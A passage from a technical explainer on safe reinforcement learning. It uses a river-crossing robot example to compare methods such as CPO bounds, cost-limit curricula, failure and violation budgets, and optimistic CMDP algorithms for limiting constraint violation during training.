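At least one of the two must therefore reach θK/3. With θ = 0.3, that is 100 over 1,000 days and 200 over 2,000, so the average stays at 0.1 per day however many days pass.

Knowing exactly how the gauge errs helps the robot only a little. With known Gaussian noise it can eventually tell such rivers apart, but the highest setting that is safe every day depends on the river's largest shift, and noise makes the largest values of a distribution very hard to estimate. Aggarwal proves that regret and hard violation then cannot both grow as slowly as K^0.99, or any other power of K below 1. Their daily averages might still fall to zero, but at least one would do so extremely slowly. The difficulty comes from the noise, since earlier algorithms keep both quantities close to √K when the readings are exact, even if the constraint changes from day to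 day.

### Why hard violation is still within reach

Efroni and colleagues do bound hard violation from noisy data, and there is no contradiction, because they judge each policy by its average cost. At setting 1/2 on river B, the excess is θ on half the days and −θ on the other half, so on average it is zero. Judged that way, 1/2 is safe on both rivers, and the robot doesn't need to know which one it is on. Aggarwal explains that the two settings differ in where one takes the positive part. At setting 1/2 on river B,

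max(0, average excess) = 0, but the average of max(0, excess) = θ/2.

The policy with one-minute and seven-minute trips shows the same gap, with 0 on one side and 4/3 on the other.

A robot can learn an average from noisy readings as long as the distribution behind them stays the same. Stradi and colleagues describe the usual method for a learner that sees the cost of every option after each round. After k rounds, its estimates are off by roughly 1/√k. The learner subtracts that error from each strategy's estimated cost and rules out only the strategies that still look unsafe. The best strategy therefore always stays available, and whatever the learner picks in round k exceeds the limit by at most about 1/√k. Over K rounds, these excesses add up to roughly 2√K, multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. Without the constant, the total is about 63 for 1,000 rounds and 200 for 10,000,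 so ten times as much training brings only about three times as much hard violation. Stradi and colleagues add that learners in CMDPs handle unknown constraints in essentially the same way. A robot that already has a safe policy can instead rule out every strategy that might be unsafe.

Old readings become misleading if the average costs drift. Stradi and colleagues measure the drift by C, the total distance over all rounds between the true average costs and some fixed reference. If one route runs 0.1 above its usual cost in 100 rounds out of 1,000, C is at most 10. Their algorithms keep hard violation to about √K + C without knowing C in advance, provided that some strategy stays strictly within the limit throughout. When the learner sees only the cost of the option it chose, as a robot on a river does, the guarantee for regret is much weaker, at about √K + C√K. Ignoring constants, a drift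 of 32 over 1,000 rounds makes the regret bound as large as the number of rounds, while the bound on hard violation is only about 64. If the averages change substantially in every round, C grows in proportion to K and neither bound guarantees anything useful. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than K when the constraints change arbitrarily and the strategy it competes with has to meet them only over the long run.

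## Relaxed limits that tighten during training

The two algorithms that never left their starting tile on RiverGrid had to obey the final limit from the first episode. Trainers who can accept more exposure early in training could start with a looser limit and tighten it later, so that the agent first learns to get across and then learns to do it quickly. Shperberg and colleagues built a method on this idea and derived a bound on the total cost accumulated during training. The bound is easy to calculate, but with ordinary settings it exceeds the largest cost the agent could accumulate.

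### Two limits and a schedule

In relaxed exploration constrained reinforcement learning, the agent trains for B episodes under a limit d_train, and its final policy must then respect a limit d_deploy, which is the same or lower. The objective is to deploy the most rewarding policy possible. It doesn't include the constraint cost incurred during training, so any bound on that cost has to come from the limits the trainers choose.

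Their method, the cost-limit curriculum, takes an existing constrained learning algorithm and gives it a new limit in every episode. If p = b/B is the fraction of training completed by episode b, the linear schedule sets

limit = (1 − p) × d_train + p × d_deploy.

The other two fixed schedules put a different weight on d_train, which also falls to 0 by the end of training (the rest of the weight goes on d_deploy). The cosine schedule uses cos(πp/2), where π is the number 3.14… and not a policy. The exponential schedule uses (e^(−p) − e^(−1))/(1 − e^(−1)). Suppose the river robot trains for 1,000 episodes while its limit falls from 15 minutes to 3:

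| Schedule | Limit halfway through | Average limit | Sum of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 11.5 | 10.6 | 10,600 |
| Linear | 9 | 9 | 9,000 |
| Exponential | 7.5 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Strict throughout | 3 | 3 | 3,000 |

The limit can reach its final value before training ends. *Safety Modulation* (2025) lowers it at a steady rate for a set number of training rounds and then holds it constant. According to the paper, an agent's early predictions of cost are poor, so starting with a strict limit would punish it for dangers that don't exist. If the river robot's limit fell from 15 to 3 over the first 200 episodes and stayed at 3 for the other 800, the limits would add up to only 4,200 minutes.

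### A schedule that waits for the agent

A fixed schedule tightens whether or not the agent has learned anything. Shperberg and colleagues therefore also wrote an adaptive version, which works as follows:

1. Start at d_train and run two windows of W episodes each.
2. Compare the average reward and cost in the latest window with those in the window before. If either has changed by more than a set fraction (10% in their experiments), keep the present limit and check again after the next episode.
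3. If both are steady and the average cost c is within the present limit, set the new limit to c − (c − d_deploy)/(B − b), but never below d_deploy.
4. If both are steady but the cost is above the limit, the agent is stuck, so add noise to its policy to make it explore.
5. After step 3 or 4, wait at least W episodes before the next check.

Say W is 20, the limit is still 15 at episode 400, and the robot has settled at 9 minutes in the water. The new limit is 9 − 6/600 = 8.99. Nearly all of the drop from 15 comes from matching the limit to the robot's current 9 minutes.

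The limit tightens very little for a robot that uses all of it, because the formula closes one episode's share of the remaining gap but the algorithm applies it at most once every W episodes. If the algorithm is followed as written, a robot whose cost always equals its limit would see that limit fall from 15 to only about 12.6 over the 1,000 episodes, then drop to the deployment limit of 3 in a single jump.

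The adaptive schedule also makes the total hard to predict. If the robot's results never settle, its limit stays at 15 and the limits add up to 15,000. With a fixed schedule, the trainers know the sum before they start.

### How far one update can overshoot

The sum of the limits bounds the total cost only if the robot obeys each limit, and learning algorithms don't obey them exactly. Bounding the total therefore also requires a bound on how far the robot exceeds each limit. Achiam and colleagues proved such a bound for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO).

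To predict a new policy's cost, CPO estimates the cost advantage of each action under the present policy πₖ. This is the extra future cost that the action brings in a given state compared with the policy's usual behavior there. The costs are discounted: with a discount factor γ, a cost of 1 that arises t steps into the episode counts as γ^t. The predicted cost of a new policy π is then

predicted cost = C(πₖ) + (average cost advantage of π's actions)/(1 − γ),

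where the average is over the states that πₖ visits. As a trust-region method, CPO keeps this prediction within d and keeps the new policy close to πₖ, which here means an average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the two policies' choices of action in a state.

The only error comes from averaging over the old policy's states instead of the new one's, and the proof bounds this error in three steps.

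1. The two policies' visiting frequencies, added up over all states, differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference between their action probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences in each state).
2. Each unit of difference in visiting frequency changes the prediction by at most ε/(1 − γ). To get ε, take the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in every state, ignore the sign, and keep the largest value.
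3. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference in action probabilities is at most √(KL/2), so its average is at most √(δ/2).

Multiplying the three gives

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

The second term is the slack. To illustrate ε, suppose the robot decides once, at the start, whether to wade straight across at a cost of five minutes or stay dry. Without discounting, raising the probability of wading by 0.02 gives an ε of 5 × 0.02 = 0.1.

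Achiam and colleagues also derived an update with no slack. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost and compares the sum with the limit, so every policy complies as long as the first one does. They didn't use it because its steps can be tiny when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a robot one minute below its limit could change its policy by a KL divergence of only about 0.0000005, even if the predicted cost did not rise. Their experiments allowed 0.01, 20,000 times as much.

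CPO did much better in those experiments than its worst case. Simulated robots ran in circles inside a narrow safe zone, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO's cost stayed close to the limit, and almost exactly on it for the simplest robot. A primal-dual method with the same trust region often overshot the limit. With a four-legged robot, the primal-dual method roughly complied for about 350 rounds, but once the robot learned to run, the penalty on cost could not rise fast enough to keep it within the limit.

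### Adding up the whole of training

Shperberg and colleagues replace d with the scheduled limit and add the inequality up over all B episodes. A linear schedule averages halfway between its two ends, so

total cost ≤ B (d_train + d_deploy)/2 + sum over episodes of √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

The left-hand side is total cost, not excess. For the river, the first term is 1,000 × (15 + 3)/2 = 9,000 minutes, three times the 3,000 minutes it would be with the strict limit.

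They suggest that trainers choose the total first and work back to the starting limit. If A is the allowance and one ignores the slack,

d_train = 2A/B − d_deploy.

An allowance of 6,000 minutes permits a starting limit of 12 − 3 = 9 minutes. The team could also start at 15 minutes, reach 3 after 500 episodes and stay there, which also adds up to 6,000. If the allowance is below 3,000 minutes, no schedule that tightens to 3 stays within it, and the team has to train for fewer episodes.

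The slack spoils this calculation. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 140 minutes per episode.

An episode lasts only 60 minutes, so the bound would hold even if the robot spent the whole episode in the water. The bound is even looser with the settings in the original CPO experiments, where γ = 0.995 makes the slack about 5,600 times ε. With ε = 0.1, the slack is roughly 560, while the cost limits in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10.

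Discounting causes a second problem, because minutes in the water count for less later in the hour. With γ = 0.99, the last minute counts as 0.99^59 ≈ 0.55. A robot that enters the water only at the end of the hour can stay in for more than five minutes under a limit of 3, and for 24 minutes under a limit of 15. Converting a bound on discounted minutes into a bound on actual minutes requires dividing by 0.55, which raises the 9,000 to about 16,300 before any slack.

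The table shows the 1,000-episode schedule with both corrections applied. The robot can't spend more than 60,000 minutes in the water, so a figure is informative only if it is below 60,000.

| γ | δ | ε | Slack per episode | Bound on discounted total | Bound on minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 140 | 149,000 | 270,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 14 | 23,000 | 41,600 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 10,400 | 18,800 |
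| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 10,300 | 5 million |

A lower discount factor greatly reduces the slack, but it doesn't help here. At γ = 0.9, a full hour in the water has a discounted cost of just under 10, so every policy satisfies a limit of 15. A lower discount factor would make more sense for tasks that last only a few steps.

The remaining option is to make smaller updates, as in the second and third rows, where δ is a hundredth of its usual value. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so each step is about a tenth as long and the robot needs about ten times as many to get equally far. With one update per episode, training takes ten times as many episodes, and the first term of the bound grows from 9,000 to 90,000. The trainers can't set ε directly either, because it depends on how the policy changes. In the wading example, an ε of 0.01 means raising the probability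 of wading by 0.002 at a time, so the robot needs 300 updates to reach 0.6, where its expected cost is three minutes. These updates would fit into 1,000 episodes only if the robot could measure its costs perfectly.

### Exact updates and real batches

The bound assumes exact updates and averages. The software instead uses linear approximations of the reward and cost, estimates everything from samples, and shortens each step until the estimates satisfy the constraints. Achiam and colleagues recommend including a safety factor to allow for the resulting errors. In most of their experiments, they added a second cost, the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which nearly offset the errors.

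The bound also requires the update to have a solution. If an untrained robot spends 40 minutes in the water and no policy the update can reach has a predicted cost of 15 or less, CPO switches to a recovery step that only lowers the cost, and the bound doesn't cover that step. It doesn't cover the first policy either, because it applies only to policies that an update has produced.

The first policy could matter more than anything else in the calculation. The proof treats every episode as one update, but CPO needs a lot of data for each update. The smallest batch in the original experiments was 50,000 steps. At one step per minute, that is 833 hour-long episodes on the river. If the untrained robot spends 40 minutes of each episode in the water, it will have spent about 33,000 minutes there before its first update. Smaller batches would reduce that total but make the estimates noisier, so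 the policy would probably overshoot the limit more.

### Results on the river grids and in Safety Gym

The schedules help agents learn. On the original RiverGrid map, both CPO and the primal-dual method PPO-Lagrangian learned the best policy with each of the three fixed schedules.

Shperberg and colleagues built a second map to show how starting with a loose limit can backfire. Its limit is one river tile, and the agent can reach the goal by walking around the water. Both algorithms found this route when they trained under the strict limit throughout, but with each of the fixed schedules, both ended with a policy that broke the limit. The agents plausibly learned to cut through the water while it was allowed and could not unlearn this in small steps. With the adaptive schedule, both algorithms found the dry route. Both maps are small and were designed to make a point, but someone training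 an agent on a real river wouldn't know in advance which map the river resembles.

The larger tests used Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. A car had to drive to a target, push a box into an area or press the correct button. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step in which it entered a dangerous area, touched a dangerous object or pressed the wrong button. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with the last 500,000 under the deployment limit. Each combination of task, algorithm and schedule had five runs. The table gives the gain in reward over the same algorithm under the strict limit, as a range across the three tasks.

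| Schedule | Gain with PPO-Lagrangian | Gain with CPO | Extra cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% | Lowest |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% | Second lowest of the fixed schedules |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% | Highest of the fixed schedules |
| Adaptive | 40–900% | 15–80% | Similar to linear |

Ranking the fixed schedules by extra cost gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of their limits. The adaptive schedule earned the most reward on every task and incurred no more cost than the linear one, so it looks like the best choice for anyone who doesn't need to know the total in advance. The largest percentage gains are probably due partly to PPO-Lagrangian's low reward under the strict limit.

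The policies trained with CPO broke the deployment limit with or without a schedule, while those trained with PPO-Lagrangian met it both ways. The bound covers CPO but not PPO-Lagrangian, the method that met the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that physical systems that learn with a Lagrangian method often still need separate safeguards. The Safety Gym experiments also didn't test the bound, because Shperberg and colleagues neither set an allowance beforehand nor compared the total cost accumulated during training with the formula. It remains open whether a schedule can keep the actual total under a chosen cap.

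A looser limit doesn't always help. In *OmniPiano* (2026), agents control piano-playing robot hands, with a cost for motor power. CPO played more accurately under the two loosest of four limits than under the two strictest. CUP, which first improves the policy and then corrects its cost, played worst under the loosest limit. After 5 million steps, both methods' costs still exceeded the strictest limit.

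### What newer methods record during training

CPO responds to the limit only when the policy is already close to it, and by then a noisy estimate can push the policy over. Several newer methods respond earlier. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey) gives the agent a bonus for staying below the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. The bonus levels off, so the agent gains little by being far below the limit. The paper illustrates the danger of a larger bonus with a robot that has to cross a pond and becomes too cautious to reach the other side. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that rises steeply as the policy nears the limit. The guarantees in both papers cover how good the policy is, not the total violation during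 training.

In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) measure total constraint violation during training. Their method, C-TRPO, changes how the algorithm measures the distance between policies. The distance rises as the new policy's predicted cost approaches the limit and is infinite beyond it, so the algorithm takes shorter steps towards the limit than along it. If a policy breaks the limit anyway, C-TRPO works only on lowering the cost until it falls to 80% of the limit.

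The worst-case overshoot has the same form as CPO's, but with a smaller δ because the cost term uses up part of the permitted distance. The river bound is still too loose to be useful. If the cost term used half of the distance, the slack would fall from 140 minutes to 99, which is still more than the maximum possible in an episode.

In their experiments, ten algorithms trained on eight simulated tasks for 10 million steps, with five runs each. C-TRPO had less hard violation than CPO on six of the eight tasks. The largest difference was 105 against 1,142, but several of the others were within the spread between runs. P3O, which relies on a fixed penalty, had less hard violation than C-TRPO on six tasks and none on one, but it often earned far less reward, such as 0.9 against C-TRPO's 30.3 on one task. A Lagrangian version of the trust-region method finished within the limit on average but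 accumulated much more violation during training than the other methods that finished safe.

These totals have one term for each policy update. A robot runs many episodes between updates, so its hard violation summed over all episodes would be much larger.

Other papers report how often or how badly methods break the limit instead of adding up the violation. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a trust region with a penalty so that each update has a solution even when the current policy is unsafe. This adds a term to the worst-case bound for any violation the update can't remove. In the paper's experiments, with a limit of 25, FOCOPS, a faster approximation of CPO, had costs above 100 in some episodes, while CPO rarely broke the limit after its initial exploration. The paper's own method met the limit on six of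 eight tasks in the final tests and exceeded it on the other two, with average costs of about 30 and 31.

CPO looks less safe in the tests in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026). CPO and C-TRPO each ended above the cost limit of 25 on three of four navigation tasks. CSPO is a primal-dual method that adds an extra penalty on cost whenever the policy is over the limit. This penalty is larger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy, so the policy returns to safety faster without overshooting. CSPO finished below the limit on all nine tasks.

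Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long a violation lasts and what fraction of training rounds break the limit, and CSPO did well on both. However, that fraction excludes the first 30% of training, when the robot would probably do most of its damage on a real river.

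## A fixed allowance for the whole of training

A tightening schedule bounds the total violation only if the agent obeys each limit. The team can instead set a total allowance in advance, subtract every wet minute from it, and end training before it runs out.

### Stopping in time

Suppose the team allows the river robot 600 minutes in the water for the whole of training. Before each episode, the team checks whether the minutes left cover the most that one episode could use. If they don't, training ends. The total time the robot actually spends in the water therefore can't exceed 600 minutes, however badly it behaves.

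The rule also guarantees a minimum number of episodes:

guaranteed episodes = allowance / worst case per episode, rounded down.

An episode lasts 60 minutes, so the robot is guaranteed 10 episodes. If the team always pulls it out after 15 minutes in the water, it is guaranteed 40. Training usually lasts longer, since most episodes use less than the worst case. A robot that spent five minutes in the water every time would get 109 episodes without the pull-out and 118 with it. But the team has to be able to enforce the worst case. It can do this for a wading robot by pulling it out with a rope, but not for a drone, because nobody can interrupt a crash halfway.

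None of this guarantees that the robot learns anything. An untrained robot that spends 40 minutes of each episode in the water gets 14 episodes. Constrained Policy Optimization would use up the allowance before its first policy update if its batches were as large as those in its original experiments.

### A budget of failures

If the allowance is small, the method must learn from tens of episodes. Engineers often use Bayesian optimization, which keeps an existing controller and searches for good values of a few settings, such as the river robot's heading and speed. Each trial is one episode with fixed settings. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results so far to predict the score of every untried combination of settings and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The method chooses the next trial from these predictions and uncertainties. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization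 for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constrained versions, which may break the limits any number of times during the search, from safe versions, which must never break them. A fixed allowance falls between the two because it permits violations only up to a set total.

Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, allow at most B failures in T trials, where a failure is any trial that breaks at least one constraint. Their method switches between two ways of choosing the next trial:

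- Safe search considers only settings whose estimated probability of meeting every constraint is at least ρ. It picks the most promising of these.
- Risky search considers all settings and multiplies each one's promise by its probability of meeting the constraints. It can jump to an unexplored region, but it still avoids places that have already proved bad.

The method uses risky search while ρ is at most 50% and safe search above that. To adjust ρ, it works with z, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share ρ of the area to its left. A ρ of 1% corresponds to z = −2.33, 50% to 0 and 99% to 2.33. After each trial, with b failures and n trials left,

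new z = z + (2.33 − z) × F/b + (−2.33 − z) × b/(2n),

where F is 1 if the trial failed and 0 if it did not. The middle term raises ρ after a failure, and more sharply when few failures remain. The last term slowly lowers it again, and faster when there are many failures left for the remaining trials.

With a budget of 10 failures in 100 trials, the method starts with ρ at 10%. A safe first trial lowers it to 9%, and a failed one raises it to 18%. Four failures in a row would raise it to 55%, and the method would then use safe search if it had already found a safe setting, or risky search until it found one. If a failure leaves only one more in the budget with 50 trials to go, ρ jumps to about 99%. Without further failures, it doesn't fall back to 50% until about the last dozen trials, when the method can risk its last allowed failure.

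Once the failure budget is used up, the method fixes ρ at 99% and continues the safe search. This is a weaker guarantee than a cap on failures. If each of 50 remaining trials had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one more failure would be about 40%, and the 1% is only the model's estimate. A team that can accept at most ten failures therefore has to stop the search after the tenth.

Marco and colleagues compared their method with two standard constrained methods, which they stopped when the budget ran out. The score is the gap between the best safe setting found and the best possible one, so lower is better.

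| Test function | New method | PESC | EIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman, 6 settings | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Michalewicz, 10 settings | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

On both functions, the spread between runs was larger than the gap between the new method and PESC. The new method had a budget of 10 failures in 100 trials, but on the harder function only 28% of its trials were safe on average. A run that completed all 100 trials within the budget would have had at least 90 safe ones, so a typical run must have either ended early or exceeded the budget.

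The other two tests were closer to practical use. One involved shrinking a neural network below 15 kilobytes while keeping it accurate, with 5 failures allowed in 20 trials. The best network made errors on 0.76% of images and took up 12.4 kilobytes. The other involved balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with 15 failures allowed in 100 trials. The new method did better on both than the methods it was compared with.

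In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, a follow-up on a real four-legged robot, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) suggest why some failures are worth allowing. The robot learned to jump as high as it could. If the motors drew too much current, they shut down and the robot landed badly. It failed 10 times in 50 trials, with no cap on failures. Its best jump raised its body to 78 centimetres, against 65 with manual tuning, and the settings for that jump were close to the ones that made it crash. They also tested SafeOpt, a well-known safe method, on a simulated problem with several separate safe regions. All of its trials were safe, but it never left the region where it started.

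### Budgeting the size of violations

Counting failures treats an overrun of ten seconds the same as one of ten minutes. *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) instead deducts an amount from the budget based on the size of each violation. In the paper's experiment, this amount is the square of the excess, so a budget of 25 would allow 25 overruns of one minute or a single overrun of five minutes.

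Before each trial, the method rules out every setting that is too likely to use more than a chosen fraction of the remaining budget. The proof of the guarantee is short. If each trial stays within the remaining budget with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever happened before, all T trials do so with probability at least

(1 − ε)^T.

To be 95% sure of completing 20 trials within the budget, the team has to set ε at about 0.26%. In the other 5% of cases, the search stops only after a trial has exceeded the budget.

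Xu and colleagues tested the method on a detailed simulation of a cooling system, where it adjusted a valve and two fans to save power. Refrigerant above a set temperature wears out the compressor, but brief small excesses do little harm. With a violation budget of 10, the method cut power use by about 9% in 20 steps, much faster than a safe method and slightly faster than an ordinary constrained one. The ordinary constrained method's violations totaled more than ten times that budget. Doubling the budget to 20 hardly helped.

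The guarantee requires a safe starting setting and depends on the quality of the Gaussian process model. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimization use a rule of thumb to set the model's margin of error, which often invalidates the theory. They also report that one team traced actual safety violations to wrong model settings. The probabilities in Xu and colleagues' method depend on the same kind of model.

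### One budget for every episode

Bayesian optimization suits a controller with a few settings. For an agent that must learn what to do in every state, Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, place a hard budget B on the total cost of all K episodes. This is the knapsack setting, named after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of limited size.

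The learner keeps a running estimate of every action's reward, cost and consequences. Before each episode it computes the best policy for those estimates, using optimism: it treats actions it has rarely tried as more rewarding and less costly than the data suggest. Optimism about cost sounds like the wrong way to protect a budget, and it does make the learner overspend. But trying an action also corrects the estimate, so the total overspending has a bound, G, that grows roughly with √K. Brantley and colleagues hold back enough of the budget to cover it. Each episode gets a limit of (1 − ε)B/K, and therefore

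total cost ≤ K × (1 − ε)B/K + G = B − εB + G.

Choosing ε = G/B makes the right-hand side equal to B. So with high probability, the learner stays within the budget and loses at most 2HG/B reward per episode on average, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

The guarantee assumes a finite number of states and actions and an option to skip an episode without using any of the budget, such as staying on the bank. The budget also has to be larger than G, which is hard to achieve on a real river. Suppose the river has 100 positions and four moves, an episode has 60 steps, and the budget is three minutes per episode. Even without the logarithms and an unspecified constant in the formula for G, the budget exceeds G only if training lasts more than three trillion episodes. The algorithm may do far better than its worst case. On two small grid worlds, it learned from many fewer episodes than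 earlier methods, with a lower total cost, but those tests had an ordinary limit per episode instead of a hard budget.

A training budget is also a poor substitute for a limit on the final policy. If the river team spreads 600 minutes over 100 episodes, each episode gets six minutes. The best policy for that budget is to wade straight across every time, at five minutes a trip, which breaks the deployment limit of three. Over 1,000 episodes, each gets 0.6 minutes, and the best the robot can do is use the ford in three episodes out of ten, for an average reward of 7.2 instead of 32. McMahan and Zhu (2023) object more generally, in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, that the final policy in knapsack models need not satisfy any constraint, so the team has to impose the deployment limit separately.

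### Finding the unsafe actions

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) show that when a violation gives a clear signal, such as a collision, an agent can find every unsafe action after a finite expected number of tries.

In their simplest case, the agent chooses from a fixed list of options, and an option counts as safe only if it never does damage. The agent drops an option as soon as it does damage once. It never drops a safe option by mistake, and an option that does damage with probability μ lasts 1/μ tries on average. Castellano and colleagues call each try of an unsafe option an exposure, whether or not it does damage, and prove that

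expected exposures ≤ sum of 1/μ over the unsafe options.

If the river has three unsafe crossings, which damage the robot with probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/100, the bound is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 exposures. The number of damaging trips is much smaller and is guaranteed not to exceed three, because the robot drops each crossing the first time it does damage.

A finite number is enough when the team tolerates no risk, because one damaging event shows that a crossing is unsafe. If the team instead allows damage on up to 10% of trips, a single accident proves nothing, so the robot has to keep trying a crossing until the accidents are too frequent to be bad luck. It also needs a gap between safe and unsafe, because it can't reliably tell 10% from 10.1% in any reasonable time. If it tests for "more than 10%" against "at most 5%" and accepts a 5% chance of dropping a good crossing, the bound is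 about 146 tries per unsafe crossing. Crossings with a risk between 5% and 10% may pass or fail the test.

With many states, an action can be unsafe because it leads somewhere from which damage is no longer avoidable. The agent therefore marks an action as unsafe if it does damage or leads to a state in which every action is unsafe. For S states and A actions, Castellano and colleagues prove that

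expected exposures ≤ (L + 1) × (S × A/ρ) × ln(S × A + 1).

Here ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability, and L is the lag, the longest possible delay before an unsafe action's damage appears. For 100 positions, four moves, a ρ of 0.1 and a lag of five steps, the bound is about 144,000 exposures. The algorithm never repeats an action in a state where that action has done damage, so at most 400 of the exposures can do damage, which is still too many for most robots.

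The proof also assumes that the agent can try any action in any state, which would require someone to be able to place the robot in the middle of the current. This is easy in a simulator. In Castellano and colleagues' simulation, a robot moved around an obstacle in a small square room and learned which actions were unsafe over two million episodes. It then learned to reach a target and did so safely in all 100 test runs. An ordinary learner reached the target safely in 49 runs after 50,000 episodes of practice, but this comparison doesn't count the two million episodes the robot had already used.

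Castellano and colleagues can also allow a few units of damage by adding the remaining allowance to the state, so that an action becomes unsafe when it might cause more damage than the allowance permits. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tracks the remaining allowance similarly. In both cases the allowance resets each episode, so it doesn't cap the total damage over training.

### When the allowance runs out first

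| Approach | What it bounds | How firmly | When the allowance is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | Actual total cost | Certain, if the worst case is right | Training has already ended |
| Failure budget, Marco and colleagues | Number of failures | No guarantee | Safe search continues |
| Violation budget, Xu and colleagues | Weighted size of violations | High probability, if the model is right | The search ends after the overspending |
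| Knapsack budget, Brantley and colleagues | Total cost of all episodes | High probability, if the budget is large enough | The learner has to stop |
| Limited exposure, Castellano and colleagues | Tries of unsafe actions | On average | There is no preset allowance |

The team can add the stopping rule to any of the other methods. This guarantees that total violation stays within the cap, but it may end training before the method has found anything useful. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies learners that face this risk and calls the moment when the budget runs out the "time of ruin".

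If the robot hasn't learned the task by then, the team can use the best policy it already knows to be safe, such as the ford, or give up the cap and allow more minutes. Deploying the latest policy without checking it is risky, and checking it uses up the allowance too. Suppose the robot's new route takes two minutes on average, well within the limit of three, and the team pulls it out after 15 minutes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the team needs about 340 trips to be 95% sure that the true average is below three. Those trips would take about 680 minutes in the water, more than the whole allowance of 600. If trip times vary little, a test that takes the variation into account needs far fewer trips, but the team still has to set aside part of the allowance for it.

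## Total violation that grows more slowly than training

A stopping rule caps the robot's minutes in the water, but it may end training before the robot has learned to cross. The team can instead let training continue and bound how fast the hard violation grows. If the robot knows neither which positions are wet nor where its moves lead, and the team has no safe policy to give it, some violation is unavoidable. As Müller and colleagues note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, an agent in this situation can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once.

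### A falling average and a rising total

Say a proof shows that hard violation after K episodes is at most 20 × √K minutes:

| Episodes | Bound on the total | Bound on the average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2,000 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 minutes | 0.02 minutes |

Researchers call this growth sublinear, which means that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation per episode tends to zero, but the total keeps rising. If the robot's seals fail after 1,000 minutes over the limit, this bound rules out failure for only the first 2,500 episodes.

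The exponent strongly affects how quickly the average violation per episode falls. If total violation over K episodes grows like K^a, halving the average requires 2^(1/(1−a)) times as many episodes. That factor is 4 for √K, 128 for K^(6/7), and 16,384 for K^(13/14).

### Solving an optimistic river before every trip

Efroni and colleagues achieve √K with OptCMDP, a method for tasks with finitely many states. It repeats five steps in every episode:

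1. For each combination of position, move and minute, average the rewards and costs seen so far and record how often the move led to each next position.
2. Attach an error width to every average. After n visits, the width for a cost is √(L/n), where L grows slowly with the length of training. The widths for the odds of each next position also shrink roughly like 1/√n.
3. Be optimistic. Subtract the width from each cost, add it to each reward, and treat any odds within their widths as possible.
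4. Find the policy and the possible odds that together promise the most reward while the predicted cost stays within the limit.
5. Run that policy for one episode and add the new data.

The fourth step would multiply an unknown policy by unknown odds. Efroni and colleagues avoid this by solving for z, the probability that the robot is at position s at minute h, makes move a and lands at position s′. Every condition is then linear in z. The probability of arriving at a position must equal the probability of leaving it in the next minute, and the expected cost is a weighted sum of the z's. The policy follows from how z divides among the moves at each position. For the river with 100 positions, four moves and 60 minutes, the linear program has 100 × 4 × 100 × 60 = 2.4 million unknowns, and the computer has to solve it again before every episode.

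Optimism makes the robot take more risks at first. In a run of a million episodes with a 5% chance of error, L is about 59. Unless the team tells the robot how much a wet move counts toward the constraint, it therefore treats the move as counting for nothing until it has made that move from the same position at the same minute about 59 times.

The violation shrinks as the estimation errors shrink. Suppose the robot knows that the ford takes two wet minutes, and its estimate for wading straight across is the true five minutes, with an error width of w. It plans as if wading takes only 5 − w minutes. If w is 2.5, wading appears to meet the limit of 3, so the robot wades on every trip and exceeds the limit by two minutes. If w is 1.25, it wades with probability 0.57 and exceeds the limit by 0.71 minutes on average. If w is 0.125, the average excess is only 0.04 minutes.

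The proof for the whole river works the same way. With high probability, all the true values lie within their widths, so the best policy always passes the optimistic test and the program has a solution. The policy it picks has a predicted cost within the limit, so its true cost can exceed the limit by at most the gap between its true and predicted costs. This holds for each episode separately, so the argument doesn't rely on episodes under the limit to offset those over it.

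It remains to add up the gaps. The errors over n visits to one combination add up to about

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n < 2√n.

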